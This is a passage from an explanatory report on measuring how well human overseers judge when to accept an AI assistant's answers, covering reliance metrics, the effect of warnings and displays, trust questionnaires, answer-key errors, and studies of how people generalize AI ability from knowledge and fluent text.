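The false-acceptance rate doesn't distinguish between errors where the assistant talked the analyst out of a correct answer and errors she would have made by herself. *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice* (Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues, 2023) introduced two measures that use her first answer to tell these cases apart.

Suppose that every reasoning item is a yes-or-no question, such as whether a study supports a conclusion, and that the analyst gets 60 of the 100 right before she sees the assistant's answer. The items then divide as follows:

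| Her own first answer | Assistant right | Assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 40 items; she accepts 40 | 20 items; she accepts 14 |
| Wrong | 30 items; she accepts 23 | 10 items; she accepts 10 |

Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often she switches to the assistant's answer when she was wrong and it was right. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often she keeps her own answer when she was right and it was wrong:

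$$\text{RAIR} = \frac{\text{switches from wrong to right}}{\text{items where she was wrong and the AI right}} = \frac{23}{30} \approx 77\%$$

$$\text{RSR} = \frac{\text{right answers kept}}{\text{items where she was right and the AI wrong}} = \frac{6}{20} = 30\%$$

The overseer is good at accepting correct advice but often fails to resist advice that is incorrect. On 14 items, she knew the right answer but abandoned it to follow incorrect advice.

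*Knowing About Knowing* (2023) also defines two simpler measures, neither of which takes account of whether the person or the AI was right. The agreement fraction is the share of final decisions that match the AI's answer, and the switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the person switches to the AI's answer. The analyst's figures are 87% and 74% (37 of 50), respectively.

RAIR and RSR leave out every item on which the analyst and the assistant agreed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude these items because agreement doesn't show whether a person relied on the AI or on herself. But the ten items on which both were wrong are among the most dangerous for an overseer, because no disagreement alerts her to the error. An older scoring method counts these ten as over-reliance. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments,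 of which ten used the older method and ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach. Reporting the false-acceptance rate alongside RSR is safest.

Schemmer and colleagues call reliance appropriate only if the person and the AI together do better than either would alone. The analyst doesn't meet this standard, because she made 69 correct decisions with the assistant, which is more than the 60 she made alone but fewer than the assistant's 70.

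In their own experiment, participants relied on the AI too little. They judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a simple AI classifier. Those who saw the advice without an explanation had a RAIR of 29.6% and an RSR of 71.9%, so they mostly kept their first answers, whether right or wrong. A single reliance score would not have shown whether rejecting correct advice or accepting wrong advice was more common, and the two mistakes call for different remedies.

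### Comparing two remedies

Suppose the ministry tries two remedies on the reasoning items. One is a general warning that the assistant often makes mistakes. The other is a display that helps her see specific errors, for example by putting the conclusion about reminders next to a description of how districts entered the pilot. With both remedies, she still accepts every answer that matches her own.

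| | No remedy | General warning | Display |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (of 70) | 63 | 49 | 63 |
| Wrong answers accepted (of 30) | 24 | 15 | 12 |
| Correct decisions (of 100) | 69 | 64 | 81 |
| d′ | 0.44 | 0.52 | 1.53 |
| Criterion *c* | −1.06 | −0.26 | −0.51 |
| RAIR | 77% | 30% | 77% |
| RSR | 30% | 75% | 90% |

After the warning, the analyst accepts 50% of wrong answers instead of 80%, but she also rejects 14 more right answers, and her correct decisions fall from 69 to 64. A manager who tracked only over-reliance would see only the improvement. The analyst's d′ hardly changes, because she has become more suspicious of all answers and only slightly better at telling right from wrong.

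With the display, she accepts half as many wrong answers and no fewer right ones. She also makes 81 correct decisions, more than the 60 she makes on her own or the assistant's 70, so the combination now meets Schemmer and colleagues' standard.

The warning could still be worth having where errors are very harmful. It prevents nine wrong acceptances but adds 14 wrong rejections, so it reduces total harm if accepting a wrong answer is more than about 1.6 times as harmful as rejecting a right one. That is probably true when approving a vaccine dose. The display would be better at any ratio, because it prevents more wrong acceptances and adds no wrong rejections.

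When most advice is right, people can also raise their overall score by accepting more of it, without getting better at telling right advice from wrong. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) found that adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But participants overrode wrong advice about as often with explanations (37.7%) as without (40.0%), and it found no evidence that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice.

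The d′ figures are imprecise with only 100 items. By a standard approximation, the analyst's original d′ of 0.44 has a margin of error of about 0.65, so she may be unable to tell right answers from wrong ones. The difference of 0.08 between the warning and no remedy is much smaller than its margin of error. The display's advantage over no remedy is more convincing, at about 1.1 with a margin of about 0.9. Testing several overseers would narrow these margins. Each remedy needs fresh items so that nobody benefits from remembering the old ones.

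### Why a trust questionnaire is not enough

A questionnaire can measure an overseer's trust in minutes. *Beyond AI Literacy* (2026), a review of ways to assess how competently people use generative AI, reports that scores on a three-item trust scale changed when a system's trustworthiness changed and predicted people's intention to rely on the system. The review adds that a high or low score alone can't establish good judgment, so the analyst's score would not show whether the answers she trusts are right.

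Questionnaires also predict reliance poorly. In *The relationship of trust and dependence*, Patton and Wickens (2024) reviewed research on automation and found that people who reported more trust did not necessarily depend on it more. When experimenters made automation more reliable, trust ratings rose twice as fast as people's use of it. A ministry that switched to a more reliable assistant might therefore see a large rise in trust ratings but a much smaller change in what staff do.

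*Not All Trust is the Same* (Spillner, Ringe and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak link between reported trust and agreement with an AI in an experiment where 298 people used its advice to predict which university students would drop out. Reported trust correlated at 0.25 with how often people agreed with the AI, so it accounted for only about 6% of the variation in agreement.

Even a stronger correlation can be misleading. *Show me the evidence* (2026), an experiment on AI-supported fact-checking, found a correlation of 0.425 between trust and agreement with the AI across all participants. Within each of the three groups it compared, however, the correlation was negative, significantly so in two. An organization that saw only the overall figure would conclude that its more trusting staff follow the AI more, when the reverse might be true among people using the same display.

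General questions about whether someone is a trusting person do no better. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) cites earlier studies in which people's propensity to trust did not predict how much they relied on AI. The ministry can still use a questionnaire to learn how staff feel about the assistant, but it should choose and evaluate its safeguards by which of the assistant's answers staff accept and reject.

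### When the test changes the behavior it measures

RAIR and RSR require the analyst to commit to an answer before she sees the assistant's, which she may not do in her ordinary work. Twenty of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used this procedure. Some researchers have recommended it to reduce over-reliance, since it makes people think for themselves first. An earlier experiment that Spillner and colleagues cite found that it worked.

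Spillner and colleagues found instead that people who had to answer before seeing the AI's advice were more likely to accept wrong advice, with odds about 1.6 times as high as those of people who saw the advice immediately. Every participant saw the same four pieces of wrong advice, so the result may reflect something about those four cases. Still, requiring an answer first could make an overseer look more or less careful than she usually is.

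The ministry can check the formal test by also mixing answers it knows to be right or wrong into the analyst's normal queue and recording only whether she accepts them. If she accepts 80% of the wrong answers in the formal test but 60% in the queue, the formal test exaggerates her over-reliance. Someone has to intercept the wrong answers she accepts before anyone acts on them.

Time pressure can also affect these measurements. Haduong and Smith asked people to judge hotel reviews with AI advice, and in one condition paid a bonus only for correct answers given within 30 seconds. Among participants who saw explanations written by a language model, both RAIR and RSR fell significantly under this time limit. People in the timed condition averaged 20 seconds per item, compared with 30 in the other conditions. If the analyst normally has two minutes for each answer, a test that gives her ten will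 probably overstate how well she judges which answers to trust.

### Including enough wrong answers

Suppose the analyst accepts all 100 recall answers, including the five wrong ones. Her measured false-acceptance rate on recall is 100%, but with only five wrong answers, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 50% to 100%. She accepts 24 of the 30 wrong reasoning answers, which puts the true rate for reasoning between about 63% and 90%. That estimate is still imprecise but much more useful.

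Rates of exactly 0% or 100% cause a further problem, because *Z* is then infinite and d′ can't be calculated. Researchers usually correct the rates slightly. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), a study of whether people can tell AI teammates from human ones, gives a common version. Applied to overseers, it is:

$$H^* = \frac{\text{right answers accepted} + 0.5}{\text{all right answers} + 1} \qquad F^* = \frac{\text{wrong answers accepted} + 0.5}{\text{all wrong answers} + 1}$$

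This correction works badly when there are far more right answers than wrong ones. On the recall items, *H*\* is 95.5/96, or 99.5%, and *F*\* is 5.5/6, or 91.7%. The resulting d′ is about 1.18, which looks like respectable discrimination even though the analyst accepted every answer. If she had accepted all the answers on a recall test with 50 right and 50 wrong, the corrected d′ would be zero.

The ministry should therefore include at least 30 wrong answers of each kind, and preferably as many wrong as right. The assistant errs on only 5% of recall questions, so experts would have to check about 600 real answers to find 30 wrong ones. They could check fewer if the ministry planted some errors.

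### Correcting for unrealistic error rates

Adding wrong answers makes discrimination easier to measure but distorts the count of correct decisions. The ministry can undo this by weighting her rates by how often the assistant is right in real work, *q*:

$$\text{share of correct decisions} = qH + (1 - q)(1 - F)$$

With *q* at 0.70, the formula gives an accuracy of 69% without a remedy and 64% with the general warning, as in the table. In a test where half the answers were wrong, the same behavior would give 55% without a remedy and 60% with the warning. Based on that test, the ministry would adopt a warning that makes its real decisions worse. The warning improves accuracy only if the assistant is right less than 60% of the time.

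Results from published experiments also need to be adjusted to the AI's real accuracy. Schemmer and colleagues' classifier was right 86% of the time, but they chose the test reviews so that it was right on half of them. Participants who saw no explanations went from 55.5% correct on their own to 53.9% with the classifier's advice, so the advice appears to have been slightly harmful. If they had responded to advice the same way when the classifier was right 86% of the time, and their first answers had been equally good whether it was right or wrong, they would have scored about 65%. Always accepting its advice would have given them 86%, so their main problem in real use would have been ignoring good advice.

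The correction assumes that how often people accept right answers, and how often they accept wrong ones, doesn't depend on how common errors are. This is doubtful. An overseer who notices many errors may become more suspicious, and one who sees none for weeks may stop looking. Withholding feedback reduces this effect but doesn't remove it, since some errors are obvious. The ministry's hidden checks in the ordinary queue also help, provided wrong answers are rare enough that the queue doesn't seem different to the overseer.

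Some experiments also use unrealistic systems and overseers. Raees and Papangelis reviewed 22 experiments, of which seven simulated the AI and 20 used people without expertise in the task or in AI. Spillner and colleagues simulated theirs because real models predicted student dropout with more than 95% accuracy, and they wanted one about as accurate as their participants, so they fixed its accuracy at 73%. This made the decision harder and more interesting, but it also meant that they measured over-reliance on randomly chosen errors. A real system's errors tend to have patterns, which an experienced overseer might learn to recognize.

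### Errors in the answer key

All these measures depend on a correct answer key, and keys often contain mistakes, such as the wrong official answer to the salt-concentration problem in *IsoSci*. Suppose the experts who prepared the reasoning items marked five of the assistant's right answers as wrong, so that the key listed 30 wrong answers instead of 25. An overseer with perfect judgment would accept those five answers, and she would be scored as accepting 17% of errors.

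Mistakes in the key distort the false-acceptance rate more when real errors are rare. If the key listed five recall answers as wrong and two were actually right, the same perfect overseer would accept those two and get a measured false-acceptance rate of 40%. Before the test, the ministry should therefore have a second expert recheck every answer marked wrong, which is quick because there are few, and a sample of those marked right.

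When rechecking the answer key, it is fairer to include equal numbers of items on which overseers agree and disagree with it. Rechecking only the disagreements would correct mistakes that make the overseers look bad but leave in place those that make them look good, such as a wrong answer based on a flawed argument that convinced both the experts and the overseers.

For questions of judgment, a second expert may disagree with the first, as the researchers in *TASTE* often did. If the answer key is built from expert opinion, a calibration gap of 10 points could reflect the overseer's overconfidence or the experts' disagreements. The ministry can get a firmer result by planting a flaw in each of several recommendations that multiple experts consider sound, such as a cost that the budget leaves out. It can then measure whether the analyst notices, although this won't show whether she can choose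 well between two sound options.

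## Why people infer sound reasoning from wide knowledge

Suppose the ministry's tests confirm the pattern in the worked example, with the analyst's confidence in the assistant about right on recall and 20 points too high on reasoning. She may be judging the assistant as she would a colleague. A colleague who could answer ten questions about measles vaccination from memory would probably also notice that the districts in the pilot had volunteered. She has had a lifetime to learn that, among people, wide knowledge is good evidence of sound reasoning.

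### How well knowledge predicts reasoning in people

Psychologists distinguish between fluid and crystallized intelligence. *Are People-Centered Intelligences Psychometrically Distinct from Thing-Centered Intelligences?* defines fluid intelligence as a general capacity to understand abstract relationships without relying on prior learning, and crystallized intelligence as how much a person has learned about the world and how well they understand it. Fluid intelligence is close to reasoning, while crystallized intelligence includes recall. Tests of factual knowledge are a good marker of crystallized intelligence, according to *Stop Worrying about Multiple-Choice*.

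People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. *A Meta-Analysis of the Correlations Among Broad Intelligences* (Bryan and Mayer, 2020) combined 60 articles on abilities such as knowledge, quantitative reasoning and spatial reasoning. The average correlation between two abilities was between 0.52 and 0.66, depending on the statistical model, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one. Bryan and Mayer's *Technical Supplement* (2020) gives a correlation of 0.77 between fluid reasoning and knowledge, but that figure comes partly from models they found to inflate correlations. The underlying studies also correct for measurement error, so raw test scores would correlate less strongly. A round figure of 0.6 is reasonable.

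With both abilities measured in standard deviations from the average, the best linear prediction of someone's reasoning from their knowledge is:

$$\hat{z}_{\text{reasoning}} = r \times z_{\text{knowledge}}$$

Take someone whose knowledge is 3 standard deviations above average, a level that about one person in 740 exceeds. If the correlation *r* between knowledge and reasoning is 0.6, their predicted reasoning is 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 standard deviations above average, which is better than about 96% of people. If *r* were 0.1, the prediction would be only 0.3 standard deviations above average, or better than about 62%.

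The correlation also determines how far off the prediction is likely to be. Actual reasoning scores spread around the prediction with a standard deviation of √(1 − *r*²), which is 0.8 when *r* is 0.6 and 0.995 when *r* is 0.1. If both abilities follow a bell curve, the chance that this very knowledgeable person reasons better than average is about 99% when *r* is 0.6 and 62% when *r* is 0.1. Someone who assumed a correlation of 0.6 when the true one was 0.1 would be almost certain of a conclusion that is only somewhat more likely than not.

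### Why the same inference can fail for an AI system

The 0.1 is hypothetical, and knowledge and reasoning are substantially related in AI systems. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) compared models' scores on eight benchmarks and found that all 28 pairs correlated positively, with a mean correlation of 0.82. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2023) also found positive correlations and a general factor of ability in 591 models. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports mean correlations of 0.56 and 0.73 from earlier studies. In *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (2023), comprehension and reasoning correlated at 0.51, with a wide 95% confidence interval of 0.19 to 0.73.

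Given these correlations, a model that knows more than another probably also reasons better, at least on benchmarks with answer keys. The analyst observes that the assistant knows more than most people and infers that it also reasons better than most people. The correlations don't support this inference, because they are only among models and don't show how any model compares with a person.

Suppose ten models all know more about vaccination than 99% of health officials, and the models that know more are also better at spotting flawed comparisons, with skill ranging from the 10th to the 40th percentile of officials. Knowledge and reasoning would then correlate almost perfectly among the models, but even the best-informed model would reason worse than most officials.

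Wide knowledge and sound reasoning are correlated among people, plausibly in part because good reasoners learn more from the limited amount they have time to read. A language model trains on far more text than anyone could read, so its knowledge is weaker evidence of its reasoning. An overseer who inferred from their wide knowledge that frontier systems of late 2026 are better at mathematics than nearly everyone would still be right. She would be wrong to expect the same when they choose between research proposals, a task on which leading models scored near chance in *TASTE*.

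### Expecting an AI's abilities to go together

People seem to expect an AI's abilities to be even more closely linked than a person's. In *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (Kelly, Kumar and colleagues, 2023), 203 American crowd workers answered 16 sets of 12 trivia questions about art history, video games, cities and math. After each set, they estimated their own score and that of another agent, either an AI system or another person. The researchers chose AI and human agents with similar accuracy on each topic. Two-thirds of participants saw the real scores after each estimate.

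Participants who never saw the real scores expected the AI to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they did, and another person to get 0.8 more. Those who saw the scores adjusted quickly over the first four to six sets, then slowly. Even after all 16 sets, they rated the more accurate AI systems about 0.6 points higher than equally accurate people.

Participants also expected the AI's performance to be much more correlated across topics than another person's, although the true correlations were similar. Those assessing a less accurate AI lowered their estimates for all four topics after the first round of feedback, even though they had been underestimating it on math and video games. By the last round, their estimates differed by topic, but too little, and stayed close to the AI's overall average.

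Participants believed that the AI's ability varied by topic. A statistical model that assigned the AI a separate ability for each topic predicted their estimates better than one that assigned it a single ability. An overseer can therefore notice that an AI is better at some things than others and still underestimate how large the differences are.

*Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) used controlled simulations of AI use to estimate how much people's belief in an AI's performance carries over from one task to another. When their belief about one task was 10 points higher, their initial belief about the next was 3 to 4 points higher, even if the tasks were unrelated. At that rate, if ten correct facts raised the analyst's confidence in the assistant's recall from 70% to 95%, her confidence in its reasoning would rise by roughly 8 to 10 points before she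 had seen it reason.

### Generalizing from one answer to another

The analyst can't test the assistant on every question, so she has to generalize from the answers she has seen. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) call the rule people use to do this the human generalization function. It takes a question, the model's answer to it, and a second question, and gives a person's belief that the model will answer the second question correctly.

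If this function is wrong, a more accurate model can be worse for its users. Suppose, in an example adapted from Vafa and colleagues, that two models can both do arithmetic. Model A can do nothing else. Model B can also do multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. A user has 100 questions of each kind. She correctly concludes that A is good only for arithmetic, gives it those 100 questions, and gets 100 right answers. She sees B succeed at arithmetic and multivariable calculus, concludes that it can do all of mathematics, and gives it all 300 questions. She gets 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones.

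Model B can answer every question that model A can, but in use its error rate is 33% and A's is zero. B gives the user 100 more right answers than A and 100 more wrong ones. She is therefore worse off with B if a wrong answer does more harm than a right one does good. Vafa and colleagues prove that for any such pair of models, provided neither is always right or always wrong, there is some pattern of use in which the weaker model performs better. The proof doesn't show that people use models in that way.

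To find out how people generalize, researchers collected 18,972 judgments about questions from 79 benchmark tasks. Participants estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered another question, and could then revise their estimate. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, they didn't revise it. A model trained on the survey data predicted, for example, that seeing an AI correctly answer a question about a television sitcom would have little effect on people's belief that it could do basic arithmetic.

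This suggests that people generalize mainly between subjects they see as related, such as chemistry and metabolism, and that not every display of knowledge makes them trust every kind of reasoning. Unfortunately, the analyst's ten factual questions and her question about reminders were all about vaccination, so she probably saw them as closely related.

In one of the survey's examples, participants saw that Llama-2 70B, an open model from Meta, had correctly answered a question about what Hume thought morality was based on. This made them more confident that it could answer a question about which of two acts was clearly wrong, stabbing someone or taking games away from a son who had skipped school. The model got the second question wrong. Vafa and colleagues chose the example to illustrate a failure, so it doesn't indicate how common such failures are.

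They then asked whether people's beliefs match what eight real models can do. Because they couldn't survey people about every model and question, they used the model trained on the survey data to predict what people would believe. They scored each prediction by:

$$\ell_\alpha = y\,b + \alpha\,(1-y)(1-b)$$

Here *y* is 1 if the AI was right and 0 if it was wrong, *b* is the predicted belief that it would be right, and *α* is the weight on wrong answers. A larger *α* represents a more cautious user, who uses the AI only if *b* is at least *α*/(1 + *α*). With *α* at 1 that threshold is 50%, and with *α* at 99 it is 99%. After rescaling so that a perfect score is 1, four of the models scored as follows:

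| Model | 50% threshold | 90% threshold | 99% threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (7B) | 0.466 | 0.397 | 0.392 |
| Llama-2 (70B) | 0.512 | 0.393 | 0.381 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.528 | 0.397 | 0.382 |
| GPT-4 | 0.569 | 0.408 | 0.379 |

GPT-4, the most capable of the eight models, had the best score at the 50% and 90% thresholds but the worst at 99%. Vafa and colleagues conclude that larger models can give people false confidence when mistakes have serious consequences. The evidence for this reversal is weak, because the best and worst scores at 99% differ by only 0.013 and come from 500 sampled pairs of questions.

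A larger problem is that seeing one answer from a model does little to help people predict where it will fail. At the 99% threshold, the scores depend almost entirely on how much people would doubt wrong answers. Scores of 0.38 to 0.39 imply that people would think a wrong answer had a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model produced it.

### Projecting human difficulty onto AI

People also generalize according to how hard a task would be for a person. Suppose a teacher thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak at math. Strong students solve 96% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 20%. After seeing the student attempt one problem, the teacher can work out the chance that the student is strong:

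| What the teacher sees | Chance that the student is strong |
|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 75% |
| Solves an easy problem | 55% |
| Fails a hard problem | 33% |
| Fails an easy problem | 17% |

A teacher is right to treat a student's success on a hard problem as strong evidence of ability, and failure on an easy one as strong evidence against it. The same inference would be a mistake for an AI system that fails on easy and hard problems equally often, because a problem's difficulty would then not affect how informative the result is.

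Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this mistake human projection. In their model, a person judges how difficult a task is for an AI by mixing its difficulty for people, *δ*ᴴ, with its true difficulty for the AI, *δ*ᴬ:

$$\tilde{\delta}^{A} = \lambda\,\delta^{H} + (1-\lambda)\,\delta^{A}$$

The degree of projection, *λ*, runs from 0 for someone who judges the AI on its own terms to 1 for someone who assumes that whatever is hard for people is also hard for the AI.

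To test this, Dreyfuss and Raux used 414 multiple-choice problems from an international math test for schools. ChatGPT, then running GPT-3.5, solved 82% of them, and its success on a problem had almost no relation to how many people solved it. The researchers asked 911 participants how likely ChatGPT was to have solved various problems, and asked 222 others how likely a randomly chosen person was to have solved them.

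On average, participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of solving a problem, which was very close to its real success rate. But they gave it about a 90% chance on the problems that people found easiest and 65% on the hardest, when its real success rate was roughly the same on both. They were overconfident about easy problems and underconfident about hard ones, and comparing only the overall averages would have hidden both errors. For each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who failed a problem, the chance participants gave ChatGPT fell by 3.2 points and the chance they gave another person fell by 6.7.

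Participants then revised an earlier prediction after seeing whether ChatGPT had solved one more problem. A success raised their belief by 1.6 points more for every 10-point increase in the problem's difficulty for humans, so solving one of the hardest problems raised it by about 13 points more than solving one of the easiest. Difficulty had a weaker effect after failures, with failure on an easy problem lowering belief by about 5 points more than failure on a hard one.

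ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2023, but these results concern how people form beliefs, and they suggest how wide knowledge could inflate trust in a model's reasoning. Most people find it difficult to remember the incubation period of measles, the storage temperature of the vaccine and the year a national schedule changed, but a language model can recall such facts easily. An overseer who assumes that what is hard for people is also hard for the model would count each obscure fact as success on a hard task and conclude that the model's general ability is high. Dreyfuss and Raux didn't test this, since all the problems in their experiment were mathematical.

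### An experiment in which easy errors mattered no more than hard ones

*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) tested the hypothesis that errors on easy tasks discourage people from using an AI tool more than errors on hard tasks do. The researchers showed 577 American adults ten attempts by the tool to draw a diagram. Participants saw one, three or five errors, either on the simplest diagrams or on the most complex. They then bid for chances to use the tool on new diagrams, each of which would earn them $0.50 if the tool succeeded.

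Average bids fell from 27 cents after the tool made one error to 24 cents after three and 21 cents after five. People who saw errors on easy diagrams bid an average of 23 cents and people who saw errors on hard ones bid 25 cents, a difference that was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.161). The margin of error allows for a difference of about three cents, as much as bids fell with two additional errors. Participants' stated expectations of AI did fall further after errors on easy diagrams (*p* = 0.036), but this was a one-sided test, and the result would miss the usual threshold for significance in a two-sided one.

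The result may also be compatible with projection, because of what else the participants saw. Suppose the teacher watches the student attempt one easy problem and one hard problem. The chance that the student is strong is 38% whether the student solves only the easy problem or only the hard one. The teacher's figures follow the Rasch model, a standard model of test scores in which an estimate of ability depends only on how many problems in a given set someone solves, not on which ones.

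Everyone in the diagram experiment saw the same ten tasks, so those who saw the tool fail on easy diagrams also saw it succeed on hard ones. Someone who fully projected human difficulty onto the tool could have reached the same estimate of its ability regardless of which tasks the tool failed. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants saw only one new result, so nothing offset it. If this explanation is right, projection is most misleading when an overseer has seen only a few striking answers, such as the successes in a sales demonstration.

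Anthis and colleagues propose instead that people rely on a tool if they can tell clearly where it succeeds and fails, even when that pattern is unlike a person's. People trust a calculator's arithmetic even though it can't hold a conversation. The diagrams came in order of difficulty, which made the pattern of errors easy to notice. An overseer of a language model can seldom see the pattern so clearly.

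### Too much trust and too little

Other researchers have worried that people trust algorithms too little. Dietvorst and colleagues described algorithm aversion in 2015. Anthis and colleagues summarize this research as showing that people stop using fairly simple algorithmic tools after seeing even minor mistakes, and judge the tools more harshly than they would a human adviser. In Schemmer and colleagues' experiment on hotel reviews, participants also relied too little on the AI. In 2019, Logg and colleagues described the opposite tendency, algorithm appreciation, in which people prefer an algorithm's advice to a person's.

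Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that projection could help explain why the evidence conflicts. If the analyst thinks of the assistant as having one general ability, its success on a task people find hard raises her trust in everything it does, and its failure on a task they find easy lowers that trust. If she had first seen the assistant miscount the letters in a word, she might have stopped using it even for looking up storage temperatures, where it was reliable.

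Which error she makes may depend on which failures she can see. She would immediately notice a wrong letter count, because counting letters is easy for her. She didn't notice the flaw in the argument about reminders, so she would have counted that argument as another success on a hard task. Overseers may therefore lose trust because of trivial mistakes and gain it from serious ones they miss. This is a conjecture, but the survey by Vafa and colleagues fits part of it. On average, its predictor put the chance that people would revise their belief at 46% after they saw a wrong answer and 32% after they saw a right one. Participants knew which answers were wrong, so the survey doesn't show how people respond to errors they miss.

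There is some evidence that people reject a good AI system because its mistakes seem inhuman. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real exchanges in which Dewey, a parenting advice chatbot, had misunderstood the question. All the answers were equally useless, but some misunderstandings were more reasonable than others. If a parent asked which car seat to buy, for example, advice about where to install it would be a more reasonable mistake than advice about baby food. Trust fell 75% more after unreasonable answers than after reasonable ones. Afterwards, 39% of the parents who saw unreasonable answers chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of those who saw reasonable ones. Only 1.3% and 3.3% respectively, or about 6 and 15 people, went on to use the chatbot.

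Projection can also lead people to use AI for everything or for nothing. Dreyfuss and Raux modeled a person who sees an AI beat people at one task and infers that it has more ability and will beat them at other tasks too. They proved that such a person would never settle on using AI for only one of two tasks, even when that was the best choice.

An experiment with 117 people tested a weaker version of this prediction. Participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a math problem to a person or an AI, and saw the result each time. The AI was right 66% of the time on both easy and hard problems, while people were right 78% of the time on easy problems and 23% on hard ones. Participants then chose who would do ten more problems of each kind. Using people for the easy problems and AI for the hard ones would give an expected 14.4 right answers out of 20, compared with 13.2 for using only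 AI and 10.1 for using only people.

When the AI had a name and other human touches, 34% of participants chose it for everything and 55% made the best choice. When the researchers presented it as a neutral "black box," 15% chose it for everything and 73% made the best choice. The strict version of the theory rules out the best choice, yet most participants in both groups made it, so they can't have been projecting fully. Dreyfuss and Raux picked the success rates to make overuse likely, so 34% isn't an estimate of how common overuse is elsewhere. Still, more than a third of a group that had seen 60 results failed to match the AI to the right task, and an overseer rarely receives that much feedback.

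Overrating an AI and underrating it may have different consequences. In *The Scaling Paradox in Human–AI Collaboration*, Qi and Wang (2026) mathematically model a worker who divides limited effort among projects and can put less into each one as the AI improves. If the worker judges the AI correctly, a larger system improves their joint performance. If the worker underrates it, results still improve, but more slowly. A worker who overrates it withdraws too much effort, and over some range a larger system makes the results worse. The model uses no data on real workers, but it identifies a risk that an upgrade could make the ministry's decisions worse if the analyst's trust rose by more than the assistant's reasoning improved.

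### Whether knowledge itself is the cause

None of these experiments isolates knowledge as the cause of trust in an AI's reasoning. They mostly show that people judge one of an AI's abilities by another, which would lead to the analyst's mistake but also to many others. Kelly and colleagues came close to testing whether knowledge is the cause, because they measured how people link an AI's abilities across topics. But three of their four topics test recall, and they didn't vary the AI's knowledge while keeping its mathematical ability the same.

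The survey by Vafa and colleagues includes some pairs in which the first question tests knowledge and the second requires reasoning, like the questions about Hume and the stabbing. Their analysis combines these with all the other pairs, but they published the data, so someone could label the questions and analyze those pairs separately. Dreyfuss and Raux varied the difficulty of math problems and the reasonableness of a chatbot's mistakes, while Anthis and colleagues varied the complexity of diagrams. The results of both studies are relevant to projection, but they apply to knowledge only if people treat recalling obscure facts as a hard task.

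There is also evidence that people can avoid this mistake. Participants in the study by Bowman and colleagues learned to trust their assistant more on facts than on reasoning.

A direct test would vary what overseers learn about the assistant's knowledge while keeping its reasoning the same. The ministry could randomly divide its staff into three groups. The first would see the assistant correctly answer ten obscure factual questions from memory. The second would see the same answers but learn that the assistant had copied them from a database. The third would see it correctly answer ten questions that everyone in the office could answer. All three groups would then judge the same set of answers to reasoning problems, half of them wrong.

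If apparent knowledge inflates trust in reasoning, the group that saw obscure facts recalled from memory should accept more wrong answers than either other group. If all three groups accept about the same number, a record of correct answers may be enough to explain the analyst's trust. The factual answers would have to match in length and style across the groups, because fluent writing can raise trust by itself.

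## How fluent text and displayed reasoning raise trust

The assistant's argument about text-message reminders was as easy to read as its answers about storage temperatures. Psychologists use the term "processing fluency" for how easily a person takes in information, and many think that people mistake it for a sign of truth. In 1999, Reber and Schwarz showed people statements such as "Osorno is in Chile" in colors that were easy or fairly hard to read against a white background. People judged the easily read statements to be true more often than chance, but not the others, although the color of the text has no bearing on whether a statement is true.

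Outside help can also distort people's sense of what they know. A 2015 study by Fisher, Goddu and Keil, cited in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro, 2026), found that searching the internet led people to overrate how well they could explain things. The usual explanation is that people mistake knowledge held by an outside source for their own. An overseer who has just read a clear explanation might likewise mistake being able to follow an argument for being able to check it.

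Some related findings have failed to replicate. In 2007, Alter and colleagues reported that people solved more trick math problems when the font was hard to read, supposedly because the difficulty made them think more carefully. In 2015, Meyer and colleagues pooled that experiment with 16 attempts to repeat it and found no effect. In 2018, a large replication project also failed to reproduce an experiment from a 2011 paper on how people use the internet as an external memory. Neither failure concerns the finding that statements seem truer when they are easy to read. But the ministry shouldn't expect a hard-to-read font to make its analyst more careful. Experiments with real AI answers are better evidence of what would.

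### Longer explanations and more confident wording

In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to estimate the chance that a language model's answer was correct. Each person saw 40 questions, either trivia or multiple-choice questions from MMLU. The answers came from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o, all old models by late 2026. The researchers chose questions that spanned the range of each model's confidence (the probability it assigned to its answer), so the models were right on only 50% to 63% of them.

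When participants saw the models' ordinary explanations, they were overconfident on the multiple-choice questions and poor at identifying errors on both kinds of question. Steyvers and colleagues measured this ability to identify errors as the chance that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher confidence rating than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing would score 0.5. Participants scored between 0.59 and 0.60, while the models' own confidence, based on their internal probabilities, scored between 0.75 and 0.78. Those probabilities therefore contained useful information about which answers were wrong, but the explanations did not convey most of it.

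In a second experiment, 179 of the participants saw responses in nine styles. Each style combined a stated level of confidence (sure, somewhat sure or not sure) with a long explanation, a short one or none. Long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and short ones 24 to 34. With no explanation, the whole response was about nine words, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." Every question appeared in all nine styles, each shown to different people, so the choice of questions can't explain the results.

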